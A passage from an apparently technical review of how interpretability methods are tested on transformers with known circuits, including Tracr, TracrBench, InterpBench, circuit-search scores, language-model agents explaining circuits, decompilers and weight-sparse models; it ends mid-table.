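The fraction model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of accuracy, and began to fail below that. In a version with 8 dimensions, the three variables that the calculation depends on, tokens:x, is_x and frac_prevs, mostly had their own dimensions, while the position variables, only one of which is on at a time, shared dimensions. The directions for tokens:x and is_x partly overlapped, as one might expect, since the two variables carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance, did not pick out the useful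 variables in this way.

The compressed model discarded tokens:a, tokens:b and tokens:c. The probe that could distinguish "a" from "b" throughout the original model should therefore fail or nearly fail on the compressed one, even though both models compute the same fractions. The amount of room a network has to store a property it doesn't use can affect whether that property remains decodable.

Compression worked less well on a program that sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, the first attention head and the MLP count how many numbers in the list are smaller, which gives the position the number should move to. A second head then moves it there. The first head attends equally to the start token and the w smaller numbers, so the start token gets a weight of 1/(1 + w). If two numbers are smaller, that weight is 1/3, and the MLP converts it to the count by computing 3 − 1 = 2.

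The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its activations did not match those of the original compiled model. The average cosine similarity between the two models' layer outputs stayed at about 0.8, while a faithful copy would reach 1. Tracr's developers traced the difference to the target position, which the compiled model stores as a one-hot vector and the compressed model seems to store as a number along a single dimension.

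The change affects what a linear probe can detect. In the one-hot version, a probe can tell whether a number belongs in the middle by reading only the dimension for the middle position. If the target position is instead encoded as a number from 0 to 4 along one dimension, a linear probe can separate high values from low ones but cannot pick out 2, the middle position. Researchers who scored the probe against the original program would count this as the probe's failure, even though the model no longer contains the one-hot variable they were looking for.

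*Tracr* calls this both a setback and an opportunity. The labels on the compiled model no longer describe the compressed one exactly, even though the training changed only W and penalised departures from the original. But it also provides a small, well-understood example of a network learning its own encoding. Networks trained with fewer restrictions may not use the program at all. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers to sort, removing one of the two layers that their RASP program needed lowered average accuracy only from 99.8 to 99.0 per cent. The smaller networks had apparently learned to count how often each possible token occurred and work out the sorted list from the counts.

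### More programs, and bigger ones

One compiled model is a weak test, but RASP programs are hard to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled *TracrBench*, a set of 121 programs with their compiled weights. They asked GPT-4 to write the programs, then wrote by hand the ones it got wrong. Each program had to compile, run and pass Tracr's own checks, and both the program and its compiled transformer had to give the right output on the same 1,000 inputs.

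Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. The largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters. GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, wrote 57 of 101 test programs correctly when given 20 examples in the prompt and five attempts at each program. It passed 96 per cent of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty was in using RASP, not in the algorithms. These scores are for 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of what current models could do.

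Tracr also limits the size of the programs. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) describes an attempt to use Tracr to compile a program that solves logic puzzles. Tracr gave every possible position its own dimension. Whenever the program combined two categorical variables, Tracr also built a lookup table with an entry for every pair of values, so two variables with 100 values each needed 10,000 entries. The researchers wrote their own compiler instead.

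*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents another compiler, which replaces these tables with a list of rules. Suppose an MLP has to recognise 1,000 five-letter words, with each letter in a separate variable. A full table has 26⁵ entries, or about 11.9 million, while a list needs one rule per word. The largest example translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. However, the model can need up to 512 layers.

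ALTA also allows loops, which RASP does not, by using the same weights in every layer. One of its programs finds whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Each position starts with its own bit, and only the first position starts out marked as done. In every layer, a position whose left neighbour is done combines the neighbour's bit with its own (1 if the two differ, 0 if they match) and marks itself done. For the input 1 0 1, the bits are

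1 0 1 → 1 1 1 → 1 1 0,

and the final 0 means that the number of 1s is even.

Another program does the same task in one layer. A head counts the 1s, and the MLP looks up whether the count is odd. To find out which program a trained transformer would resemble, Shaw and colleagues removed every rule from each program that wasn't needed for a set of training strings of up to 20 bits. A version of the loop that finds neighbours by relative position shrank to 7 rules and still worked at any length. The counting program kept 31 rules and failed on strings with more 1s than it had seen, because its entries for higher counts had been removed.

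Transformers trained on inputs and answers failed in the same way as the counting program. They handled strings somewhat longer than those in the training data, but not strings with more 1s. Shaw and colleagues did not check whether these networks count internally, so only their behaviour is known to match. Still, the networks behaved more like the program that needs fewer layers, which is a reason not to assume that a network has learned the program with the shortest list of rules.

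In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) later used ALTA to compile an interpreter for Turing machines, an idealised model of a general-purpose computer. They also built a simple solution to an algorithmic task by hand and found that standard training from random weights did not discover solutions of that kind. Compilers can therefore produce models that training would be unlikely to reach.

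### A minimum bar

Tracr's developers recommend treating success on compiled models as a "minimum bar" for a method, not full validation. Compiled models are simpler than trained ones and fit the assumptions of current methods unusually well. For example, each variable lies along its own coordinates, so someone could interpret the model just by reading the numbers in its residual stream. The developers suggest rotating the whole stream to remove this advantage. A linear probe would do equally well afterwards, since its weights can rotate too, but a method that inspects one coordinate at a time would fail.

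Compiled weights are regular enough for a neural network to translate them back into code. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network on pairs of programs and compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of the programs it produced computed the same function as the original. The network may have learned patterns specific to the compiler instead of a general way to read transformers. For similar reasons, Thurnherr and Scheurer advise researchers to use *TracrBench* for testing methods but not for developing them.

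It is less clear what to conclude when a method fails. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, so failure counts against it. *Tracr*, however, allows that a method may depend on something that only trained models have.

Edge attribution patching would plausibly fail on the sorting model. The model's last head attends to exactly one number from each position, with an attention score of 100 against 50 for the start token. At such scores the gradient of the softmax is nearly zero, so the method would give an attribution score of about zero to the edge that carries the target positions. Yet patching that edge with the target positions of a differently ordered list would scramble the output. The cause is that Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100, and the method might do much better on a trained model with softer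 attention. A failure on a compiled model is strong evidence against a method only if the cause of the failure also occurs in trained models.

Some small trained transformers resemble compiled ones in the programs they run. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrote trained networks as long RASP programs and used interventions to find a small part that was enough to do the task. When the network handled inputs longer than those in its training data, that part was often a simple, readable program. These networks had learned algorithmic tasks, though, not ordinary text. *InterpBench* (2024) tries to provide more realistic test models by training them with gradient descent while forcing them to keep a known circuit.

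## Trained models with a known circuit, and how the methods score on them

Most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, unlike those in a model trained by gradient descent, so a search method may do well on Tracr models only because they are so sparse. *InterpBench* uses semi-synthetic models, which have a circuit chosen by people and weights set by gradient descent. It takes the circuit from a compiled model and trains a new transformer so that chosen heads and MLPs do the same jobs as the compiled model's components.

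### Turning swaps into a loss

The training builds on interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2022. Researchers usually use interchange interventions to test whether a finished network matches a program. Here the same swaps supply a loss. The developers first assign each working component V of the compiled model to a component N of the new one. They then draw a base input b and a source input s, run both models on b, and replace the outputs of V and N with their values on s. The loss is

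Σ Loss[compiled model(b, V from s), new model(b, N from s)],

summed over pairs of inputs. Only the new model's weights change.

For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Suppose the base is "x a c x", the source is "x x c x", and V is the first MLP, which marks each "x". The swap then changes the compiled model's output from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. The new model's output has to change in the same way when the swap is made in its own first MLP. If a different component carried the marks, the output would stay the same and the loss would be high.

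However, this loss never tests the components outside the circuit. *InterpBench* illustrates the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2. Suppose the new network has components A = 3x, B = x and C = −x and outputs A + B + C + 2, but only A belongs to the circuit. The table shows what happens when x = 1 and we replace one component's value with its value for x = 3.

| Component swapped | Output | Required output | Squared error |
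|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The original method covers only the first two rows, so this network passes perfectly even though B and C both affect its output. *InterpBench* adds a strictness loss for the other rows:

Σ Loss[correct answer for b, new model(b, n from s)],

where n is a component that has no counterpart in the compiled model. A further term penalises wrong answers when nothing is swapped.

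### Eighty-six models

Of the benchmark's 86 models, 59 implement programs from *TracrBench* and most of the others implement programs that GPT-4 wrote. The rest include a simplified version of the name circuit from GPT-2 small. The new models usually have four heads per layer, compared with one or two in the compiled versions, so some heads are outside the circuit and a search should reject them.

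The developers trained the 16 main models until they passed two tests on every swap in the validation data: swapping a circuit component had the same effect as in the compiled model, and swapping any other component did not change the answer. The models added later scored between 99.6 and 100 per cent on nearly all of these tests. On separate test data, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9 per cent of outputs, and usually none. In models trained without the strictness loss, some components outside the circuit had large effects.

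The semi-synthetic models' weights also look more like those of ordinarily trained transformers. For the fraction program, the developers measured how far each model's weight distribution diverged from an ordinary model's, where 0 means identical. The divergence was 0.16 for the semi-synthetic model and 6.87 for the compiled one. They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of model at many thresholds, mean-ablated whatever it rejected, and recorded how accuracy changed. The semi-synthetic models' accuracies had a correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for the compiled models. Each ordinary model was a small transformer trained on the same program, which is still very different from a language model.

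### When the right circuit fails the test

The results supported the circuits when the developers mean-ablated the components outside them one at a time, but not when they set those components to zero. In the fraction model, zeroing a single outside component changed up to 43 per cent of outputs. In a model that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones, zeroing a single component changed at least 75 per cent of outputs for half of the outside components.

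A component that writes the same vector on every input could cause this. Suppose B is always 5 and the network outputs A + B − 3. The network still computes 3x + 2, and neither a swap nor mean ablation affects B, but setting B to zero lowers every answer by 5. The strictness loss allows such constants. The developers concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. If constants are the whole explanation, we can infer little from the failure about which components process the input.

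Mean-ablating every component outside the circuit at once is more of a problem, because researchers often test faithfulness this way. Accuracy on the 14 main models that output categories ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. In the fraction model, no output stayed within 0.05 of the original. With a tolerance of 0.25, 84 per cent of outputs passed, and with 0.5 almost all did, but a model that always answered ½ would also pass at that tolerance. Researchers who relied on this test would reject some circuits that the developers had built in.

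When training the main models, the developers swapped components outside the circuit one at a time, which did not directly prevent those components from having a joint effect. For the later models, they swapped a random set of these components together, with each having a 50 per cent chance of being included. This discourages one component from acting as a backup when another is disturbed.

The answer key is also coarse, because it identifies the head that carries a variable but not the direction in which the head writes it, or whether the information passes through queries, keys or values. It can therefore be used to score a circuit search, but not a probe's direction. The developers suggest training future models to use chosen subspaces, which would allow tests of distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders.

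### First scores on compiled programs

Before these benchmarks existed, researchers mostly scored search methods against circuits that people had found by hand. *InterpBench* shows how unreliable that standard can be. In GPT-2 small, swapping a component of Wang and colleagues' name circuit changed the answer in 2.8 per cent of cases on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for other components. But some components outside the circuit had a larger effect than some inside it. Swapping the first layer's MLP, which the circuit leaves out, changed the answer 99.9 per cent of the time.

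Conmy and colleagues included two compiled programs, the fraction program and one that reverses a list, in their original test of ACDC. They compared ACDC with subnetwork probing and a method that ranks components by their gradients. All three used activations from corrupted inputs. They scored each method by edge AUROC, which is high when edges in the circuit rank above the others.

| Method | Fraction of "x" | Reversal |
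|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 0.200 |
| Gradient ranking | 0.679 | 0.577 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.525 | 0.193 |

These scores are poor for such simple models, perhaps partly because Conmy and colleagues joined the points on each curve in the most pessimistic way. When they replaced activations with zeros instead, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold they tried.

Miller and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the answer key. The key for the fraction program included the edge that carries token positions, which isn't needed under resampling. When they counted only the edges needed under resampling, all three search algorithms they tested recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC's low scores therefore came from using one ablation for the search and another for the key.

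Perfect scores on compiled models can be too easy to get. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an AUROC of 1.0 on four Tracr programs. The paper counts part of an attention head as belonging to the circuit if that part writes something non-trivial to the residual stream, so measuring the size of each write would also give a perfect score.

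### Five methods on semi-synthetic models

*InterpBench* compares ACDC with four other methods on its 16 main models. The comparison includes two versions of subnetwork probing, one that masks whole components (nodes) and one that masks edges. The effect size in the table is the chance that ACDC's score on a random model is higher than the other method's score on a random model, with ties counted as half.

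| Method compared with ACDC | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |

ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing, although the two had seemed about equally good on circuits found by hand. It beat the edge-level version only slightly. *InterpBench* concludes that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but its evidence is only that a test on 16 models found no clear difference (p = 0.099). ACDC scored worse than every method except EAP on a program that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, and the developers do not know why.

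They attribute EAP's poor results to the models' very small gradients, which may result from training until every swap succeeded. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and the metric is the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the right one. The slope of this loss with respect to the logit difference is −(1 − p). If a patch moves the logit difference from 7 to −7, p starts at 0.9991 and the slope is about −0.0009. EAP predicts that the loss will rise by 14 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.013, but it actually rises by 7. EAP-IG also measures the slope at points in between, where the model is less certain, so its estimate is close to 7.

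This explanation seems incomplete. AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the edges, and when there are two possible answers, the factor 1 − p scales every edge's score on a given prompt by the same amount. The ranking changes only if gradients vanish more on some paths than on others, as they do through a saturated attention head, or if a few uncertain prompts dominate the average. The explanation works better for subnetwork probing, where a fixed penalty for keeping a component can outweigh weak gradients.

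### High AUROC, missing edges

EAP does better in a more recent comparison. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran the five methods on 16 models, 15 of them from *InterpBench*, and added two of their own. One is a graph neural network trained on other models' circuits. The other adapts PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph networks, to learn a mask for each transformer.

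The table gives medians, except in the last column, where it gives means. For precision and recall, each method could keep at most as many edges as the true circuit has. Precision is the share of kept edges that are correct, and recall is the share of true edges that the method kept. The last column measures how far the circuits' behaviour departs from the full model's as they grow from almost no edges to all of them, so lower is better. The graph network's AUROC comes from a different configuration than its other scores.

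| Method | Edge AUROC | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Departure from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 71 | 56 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58 | 58 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 60 | 59 | 0.168 |
| Graph network | 0.945 | 53 | 46 | 0.179 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 50 | 49 | 0.105 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 50 | 47 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 50 | 36 | 0.138 |

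EAP's median AUROC is close to ACDC's, but its mean is lower (0.896 compared with 0.956), so it usually works but sometimes fails badly. The two studies used different sets of models, which may explain part of the change since *InterpBench*.

Even ACDC missed more than two fifths of the true edges in the median case, despite an AUROC of 0.979. This can happen because only 5.7 per cent of the edges in the median model are true ones. For example, a model might have 262 edges, 15 of them in the circuit. If a method ranks 12 wrong edges above all 15 true ones and the other 235 below them, its AUROC is 1 − 12/247 ≈ 0.95. But a researcher who keeps the top 15 edges gets only 3 true ones.

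*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that circuit searches miss more edges than they wrongly include. It introduces CircuitLasso, which fits a sparse regression to a model's activations. On *InterpBench*'s 16 main models, missed edges made up about 81 per cent of CircuitLasso's errors, 75 per cent of EAP-IG's and 72 per cent of EAP's. CircuitLasso and EAP-IG made the same number of errors on 11 models and differed by at most one error on the other five.

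Some of these misses may be errors in the answer key. For a program that copies its input, *InterpBench* lists a circuit component even though swapping it had no measurable effect on the output. A search that correctly leaves out such a component still loses points.

The last column of Tan and colleagues' results is relevant to how researchers judge circuits in ordinary models, where the true circuit is unknown. Edge-level subnetwork probing preserved behaviour almost as well as ACDC and much better than EAP, but it recovered fewer true edges than EAP. Ranking these methods by faithfulness alone would therefore put them in the wrong order for finding the true circuit.

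### Learning from other models' circuits

Most search methods start from scratch on each model. Tan and colleagues instead train a graph network on models with known circuits, then use it to score the edges of models it has not seen. For each edge, the network receives gradients and the activations from the clean and corrupted runs. It passes messages between edges when one leads into the other, so an edge's score can depend on its neighbours. This could help when the effect of patching two edges together differs from the sum of their separate effects, as it does with backup components.

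With circuits compared at ten fixed sizes, the network had a median edge AUROC of 0.946 on the 16 held-out models. PGExplainer, which does not need known circuits for training, scored 0.950, and EAP-IG scored highest. Removing message passing lowered the network's median to 0.926, a small drop given that each of the two medians varied by about 0.014 between random seeds. With AUROC computed over every threshold, the drop was much larger, from 0.945 to 0.858. Message passing probably helps, but the network had a lower median than EAP-IG on both measures, even though it trained on known circuits and EAP-IG did not.

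Tan and colleagues also tried to add 30 *TracrBench* programs to the benchmark using the same strict training. They kept only eight, because in 21 cases the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile. Since the benchmark includes only the successes, it may favour programs that are easy to train in this way.

They also discarded 48 *InterpBench* models because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. Many of the programs just apply a function, such as squaring or adding 1, to each number separately, and can share a circuit even though their outputs differ. An average over all 86 models would therefore count a few circuits many times.

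### Can language models explain the parts?

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, which tests whether language models can explain what a circuit's components do once they have been found. The benchmark uses 84 *InterpBench* circuits with 163 components in total. The researchers traced each component back to its line of RASP code and gave it a description and one of five labels: indicator, aggregator, router, mapper or combiner. In the fraction model, the first MLP is an indicator because it marks each "x", and the later head is an aggregator.

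An agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It inspects a component's activations, proposes a role, and writes code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, it tries again, up to three times per component. It then labels the components and works out what the whole circuit does. Two language models grade the written answers, and the lower of the two grades is the final score.

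| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels (%) | 74 | 79 | 76 | 67 |
| Component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks identified (%) | 63 | 75 | 83 | 25 |
| Code that ran without error (%) | 52 | 93 | 80 | 62 |

The agents look better when judged on their labels than on their descriptions. Of the 163 components, 72 are mappers, so always answering "mapper" would score 44 per cent. Qwen chose the right label two thirds of the time but often could not describe what the component did in that program.

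Human raters examined 17 components to see where the agents went wrong. The three commercial models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, but their test plans were weaker. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4's test plans scored 1.71, Gemini's 1.41, Claude's 1.24 and Qwen's 0.71. GPT-5.4 lost much of its advantage because almost half of its code failed, often through mistakes with array shapes or library functions. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

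In one case, an agent proposed that an MLP detected spam by combining features from earlier tokens. The agent planned to patch the MLP and ablate one neuron, which could show that the MLP mattered but not that it combined those features. The proposed mechanism was also impossible, because an MLP works on each position separately.

The agent can describe the task correctly without understanding the circuit, because it also sees examples of the task. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks identified fell by 1 to 14 percentage points. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified as many tasks as their own agent running on the same model, but it performed a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases and never loaded the transformer in four.

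Khan and colleagues then tried a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. The circuit has ten components, some of them redundant. Converting some heads' outputs into logits makes those heads seem important, but intervening on them has little effect. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a correlation with the answer for a cause.

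One circuit is not enough to rank the models, and the reference answers came from the researchers' interventions rather than from a program. But Gemini's reversal shows that a model that scores well on small algorithmic circuits may not do as well on one with redundant and misleading parts.

### From weights back to code

A more ambitious test is to recover the whole program from the weights. Thurnherr and Riesen do this for compiled models with a network called a decompiler. For training data, they combined RASP functions at random, discarded the programs that failed to compile or run properly, and kept about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines. The decompiler reads each weight matrix as one token, then writes the program piece by piece.

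The decompiler was tested on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, it saw the correct code up to each point and had to predict the next piece. In the other, it continued from its own earlier output, as it would have to in practice.

| Result | Given the correct code so far (%) | Continuing from its own code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30 | 26 |
| Compiles | 60 | 91 |
| Computes the same function | 41 | 73 |

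When the decompiler continued from its own code, a smaller share of its programs were exact copies, but many more of them worked. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that it could then stay consistent with its earlier choices. One of its programs used the absolute value of a count where the original replaced negative numbers with zero. Counts are never negative, so the two programs do the same thing.

The true success rate for interpretability probably lies between 26 and 73 per cent. The lower figure counts only exact copies of the original program, which is too strict because different programs can compile to the same weights. The higher figure is too lenient because it counts any program with matching outputs, even one that computes the same function by a different algorithm, and the aim is to find the algorithm in the weights. About 60 per cent of the generated programs behaved the same as at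 least one other program in the dataset.

The decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the models it translates, so at that ratio the approach could not work on large models. The decompiler also learned from sparse, regular weights. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest training it next on Tracr's compressed models, whose weights come partly from gradient descent.

Huang and colleagues avoid both problems by rewriting a trained transformer directly as a program, without a learned translator. Their version of RASP includes softmax attention, so it can represent the unequal weights that trained heads use. The first rewrite can have exponentially many lines, so they prune and simplify it. They require the shortened program to match the network on inputs longer than those in the network's training data, including the network's mistakes, which a program fitted only to the training lengths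 would not help explain.

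## How far results on known circuits carry over to ordinary language models

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best descriptions of *InterpBench* components but correctly explained only one of ten components in Llama-3-8B. We can't tell from one case how often success on known circuits fails to carry over to ordinary models. Whether it carries over probably depends on the method, because models with known circuits differ from ordinary ones in several ways, and each difference helps some methods more than others.

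### How the models differ

Model size matters most for circuit searches. A search that wrongly keeps 1 per cent of the edges outside the true circuit adds two or three wrong edges in a model with 262 edges, but about 16,000 in a language model with 1.6 million. A true circuit of a few dozen edges would be hard to pick out from that many wrong ones.

Compiled and semi-synthetic models also perform only one task each, so most of their activity relates to that task. In GPT-2 small, the heads in the name circuit have other functions too, which a researcher has to separate from the one under study.

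A RASP program outputs one definite answer, while a language model outputs probabilities. *Tracr* points out that real circuits often consist of components that each make some tokens slightly more or less likely, which RASP cannot express. The name circuit also includes heads that lower the score of the correct name, a step few programmers would include in a program meant to find that name.

A compiled model gives every variable its own dimensions and has no superposition, so a probe never has to cancel one feature to read another. This is closer to how ordinary models work in the MLPs than in the residual stream, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that single neurons work about as well as autoencoder features in ordinary models. *InterpBench* makes the weights more realistic, but its models are still tiny and do one task each.

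### What a pass or a failure is worth

A common view is that failing on an easy case counts against a method, while passing proves little. Whether this is right depends on how often good and bad methods pass. Suppose a method has an even chance of working on language models before we test it. Let p be the chance that a working method passes the test, and q the chance that a useless one does. By Bayes' rule,

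chance that it works, after a pass = p / (p + q)

chance that it works, after a failure = (1 − p) / [(1 − p) + (1 − q)].

The values of p and q below are invented.

| Kind of test | p | q | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for bad methods too | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| Bad methods rarely pass | 0.95 | 0.10 | 90% | 5% |
| Good methods need something the test model lacks | 0.50 | 0.60 | 45% | 56% |

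The common view fits the first row and the early tests on Tracr programs, where measuring how much each part of a head writes could give a perfect score. *InterpBench* is closer to the second row. Even ACDC missed more than 40% of the true edges there, so finding nearly all of them would be a meaningful achievement.

Sparse autoencoders might be an example of the third row, where a method's failure on a compiled model is little evidence that it will fail on language models. In the compiled program for the fraction of "x", two variables are always active together, so an autoencoder would probably merge them. Ordinary text is more varied, so two features are seldom active together on every token, and an autoencoder can use the tokens where only one is active to separate them.

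Other failures are more likely to carry over. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small Boolean model with a known circuit. Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used for its attribution graphs, can represent a chain of several steps in this model as a sum of one-step circuits with the same outputs.

A small example of our own shows how this can happen. Suppose the first MLP computes D, which is 1 when A and B are both 1, and the second computes E, which is 1 when D and C are both 1. A feature that reads D and C at the second layer would show the true chain. But the feature ReLU(A + B + C − 2) can read the inputs at the first layer and write straight to the second MLP's output. Both features have the same value on every input, so neither the reconstruction error nor a sparsity penalty is lower for the true one.

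Researchers train transcoders for language models with the same kind of loss, so the problem could arise there too, though it need not always. The graph for "Dallas", for example, contained the intermediate step "Texas", and swapping that step changed Haiku's answer.

### Models that turn into code

Some researchers try to narrow the gap by training models that people can read. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted a transformer so that a script could convert it to Python after training. The model's residual stream holds named variables in separate dimensions. For each ordinary attention head, training selects one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value, and determines which key value matches each query value. The head then copies the value from a single position. A second type of head counts matches, and each MLP is a lookup table.

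Gradient descent cannot adjust all-or-nothing choices directly, so each choice starts as a mixture of the options. Training gradually lowers a temperature parameter, which pushes the mixture towards one option.

On sequences such as "a1b2b2a", where the answer is 1, the model learned a previous-token head and an induction head, and the printed code shows both. The programs were more than 99 per cent accurate on five of seven algorithmic tasks, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, they fell further behind standard transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. But on a small dataset for finding names of people and places in news reports, the restricted program did better than a standard transformer, with an F1 of 76.1 compared with 70.5.

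A program can be hard to understand as a whole even when each line is readable. A program that sorts eight tokens is about 300 lines long and relies on rules of thumb. For example, one head attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and a 4 when filling the later ones.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retrained these models in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* and counted an answer as correct only if every token was correct. The table shows their best models before they improved the training data.

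| Task | Correct tokens (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Addition, with hints | 91.5 | 39.7 |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.9 | 16.5 |
| Addition | 75.1 | 2.7 |

Better training data raised accuracy on addition to 76.3 per cent. Making the choices discrete can also make a good solution much less accurate. At one point in training, an addition model got 90.5 per cent of answers right with its choices still mixed, but the Python program extracted from it then got only 14.2 per cent right.

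The code helped explain some errors. One program, which counts how often each value occurs, had a perfect test score but answered "six" when given seven 4s. Lee and colleagues found that it counted to seven correctly but had no output label for seven, because seven was never an answer in the training examples. After they added examples with larger counts, five retrained models were correct on all 335,922 inputs in the range they checked. For the ranking program, they traced individual errors to the weight it gave a correct count but could not recover the full algorithm.

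*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discrete Transformer, which has even simpler parts. The model's residual stream is a list of single numbers. Each head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP usually turns two numbers into one. After training, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head copies the number a fixed distance back or the largest or smallest number in a window. They then search for a formula that reproduces each MLP.

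In one example, this method recovered a program for the parity of the last two inputs. It extracted algorithms about as well as MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, on the discrete tasks that both can handle. It also handles continuous values. But the formula search depends on each MLP having very few inputs, and an MLP in an ordinary language model reads thousands of numbers.

### Language models with few connections

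In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) kept next-token prediction as the training task but limited the number of connections in the model. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

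They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a set loss with everything else mean-ablated. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

The quote circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP marks the opening quote and separately records its type. A later head uses the mark to find the quote and copies its type to the end of the string.

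In another model, a circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, much as the compiled program does for the fraction of "x", and a later head applies a threshold. This suggests that the circuit could confuse a long nested list with a short flat one, since two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average, 0.05, as one among 20. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause errors in the model, and also in dense models of similar ability. The readable model therefore helped predict how ordinary ones would behave, though the shared failure does not prove that they share a mechanism.

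Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls training them "a terrible cost". Gao's team therefore trained "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and a dense one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, so bridges to large models remain untested.

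Researchers still have to search for a sparse model's circuits, and they have no known circuit to check the result against. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the smaller circuits on two of three tasks, then showed how the search can go wrong. In a nonsense task, a sentence about a girl had to continue with "when" and one about a boy with "is". Ordinary stories would be unlikely to teach a model this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. For comparison, the circuit for choosing between "she" and "he" had about 10 nodes.

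Drori also searched for the circuit that completes sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In every search prompt, the two people were of opposite genders. When both had the same gender, the full model still predicted the right pronoun 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits almost always predicted the wrong one, because they used the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's.

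Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. He used zero ablation, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. One reply to the post suggests letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit cannot depend on errors that happen to cancel.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task at all. They set a single MLP weight to zero, find where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model for a short rule that describes those places. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies:

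recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss) / (rise in loss with the weight removed everywhere).

If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring it only where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.002, recovery is 0.8. A rule passes if it applies to no more than half of all positions, recovery is at least 0.75 when the weight is restored at those positions, and recovery is at most 0.25 when it is restored everywhere else. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rules passed reliably on new text.

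| Model | Weights with a reliable rule (%) |
|---|---|
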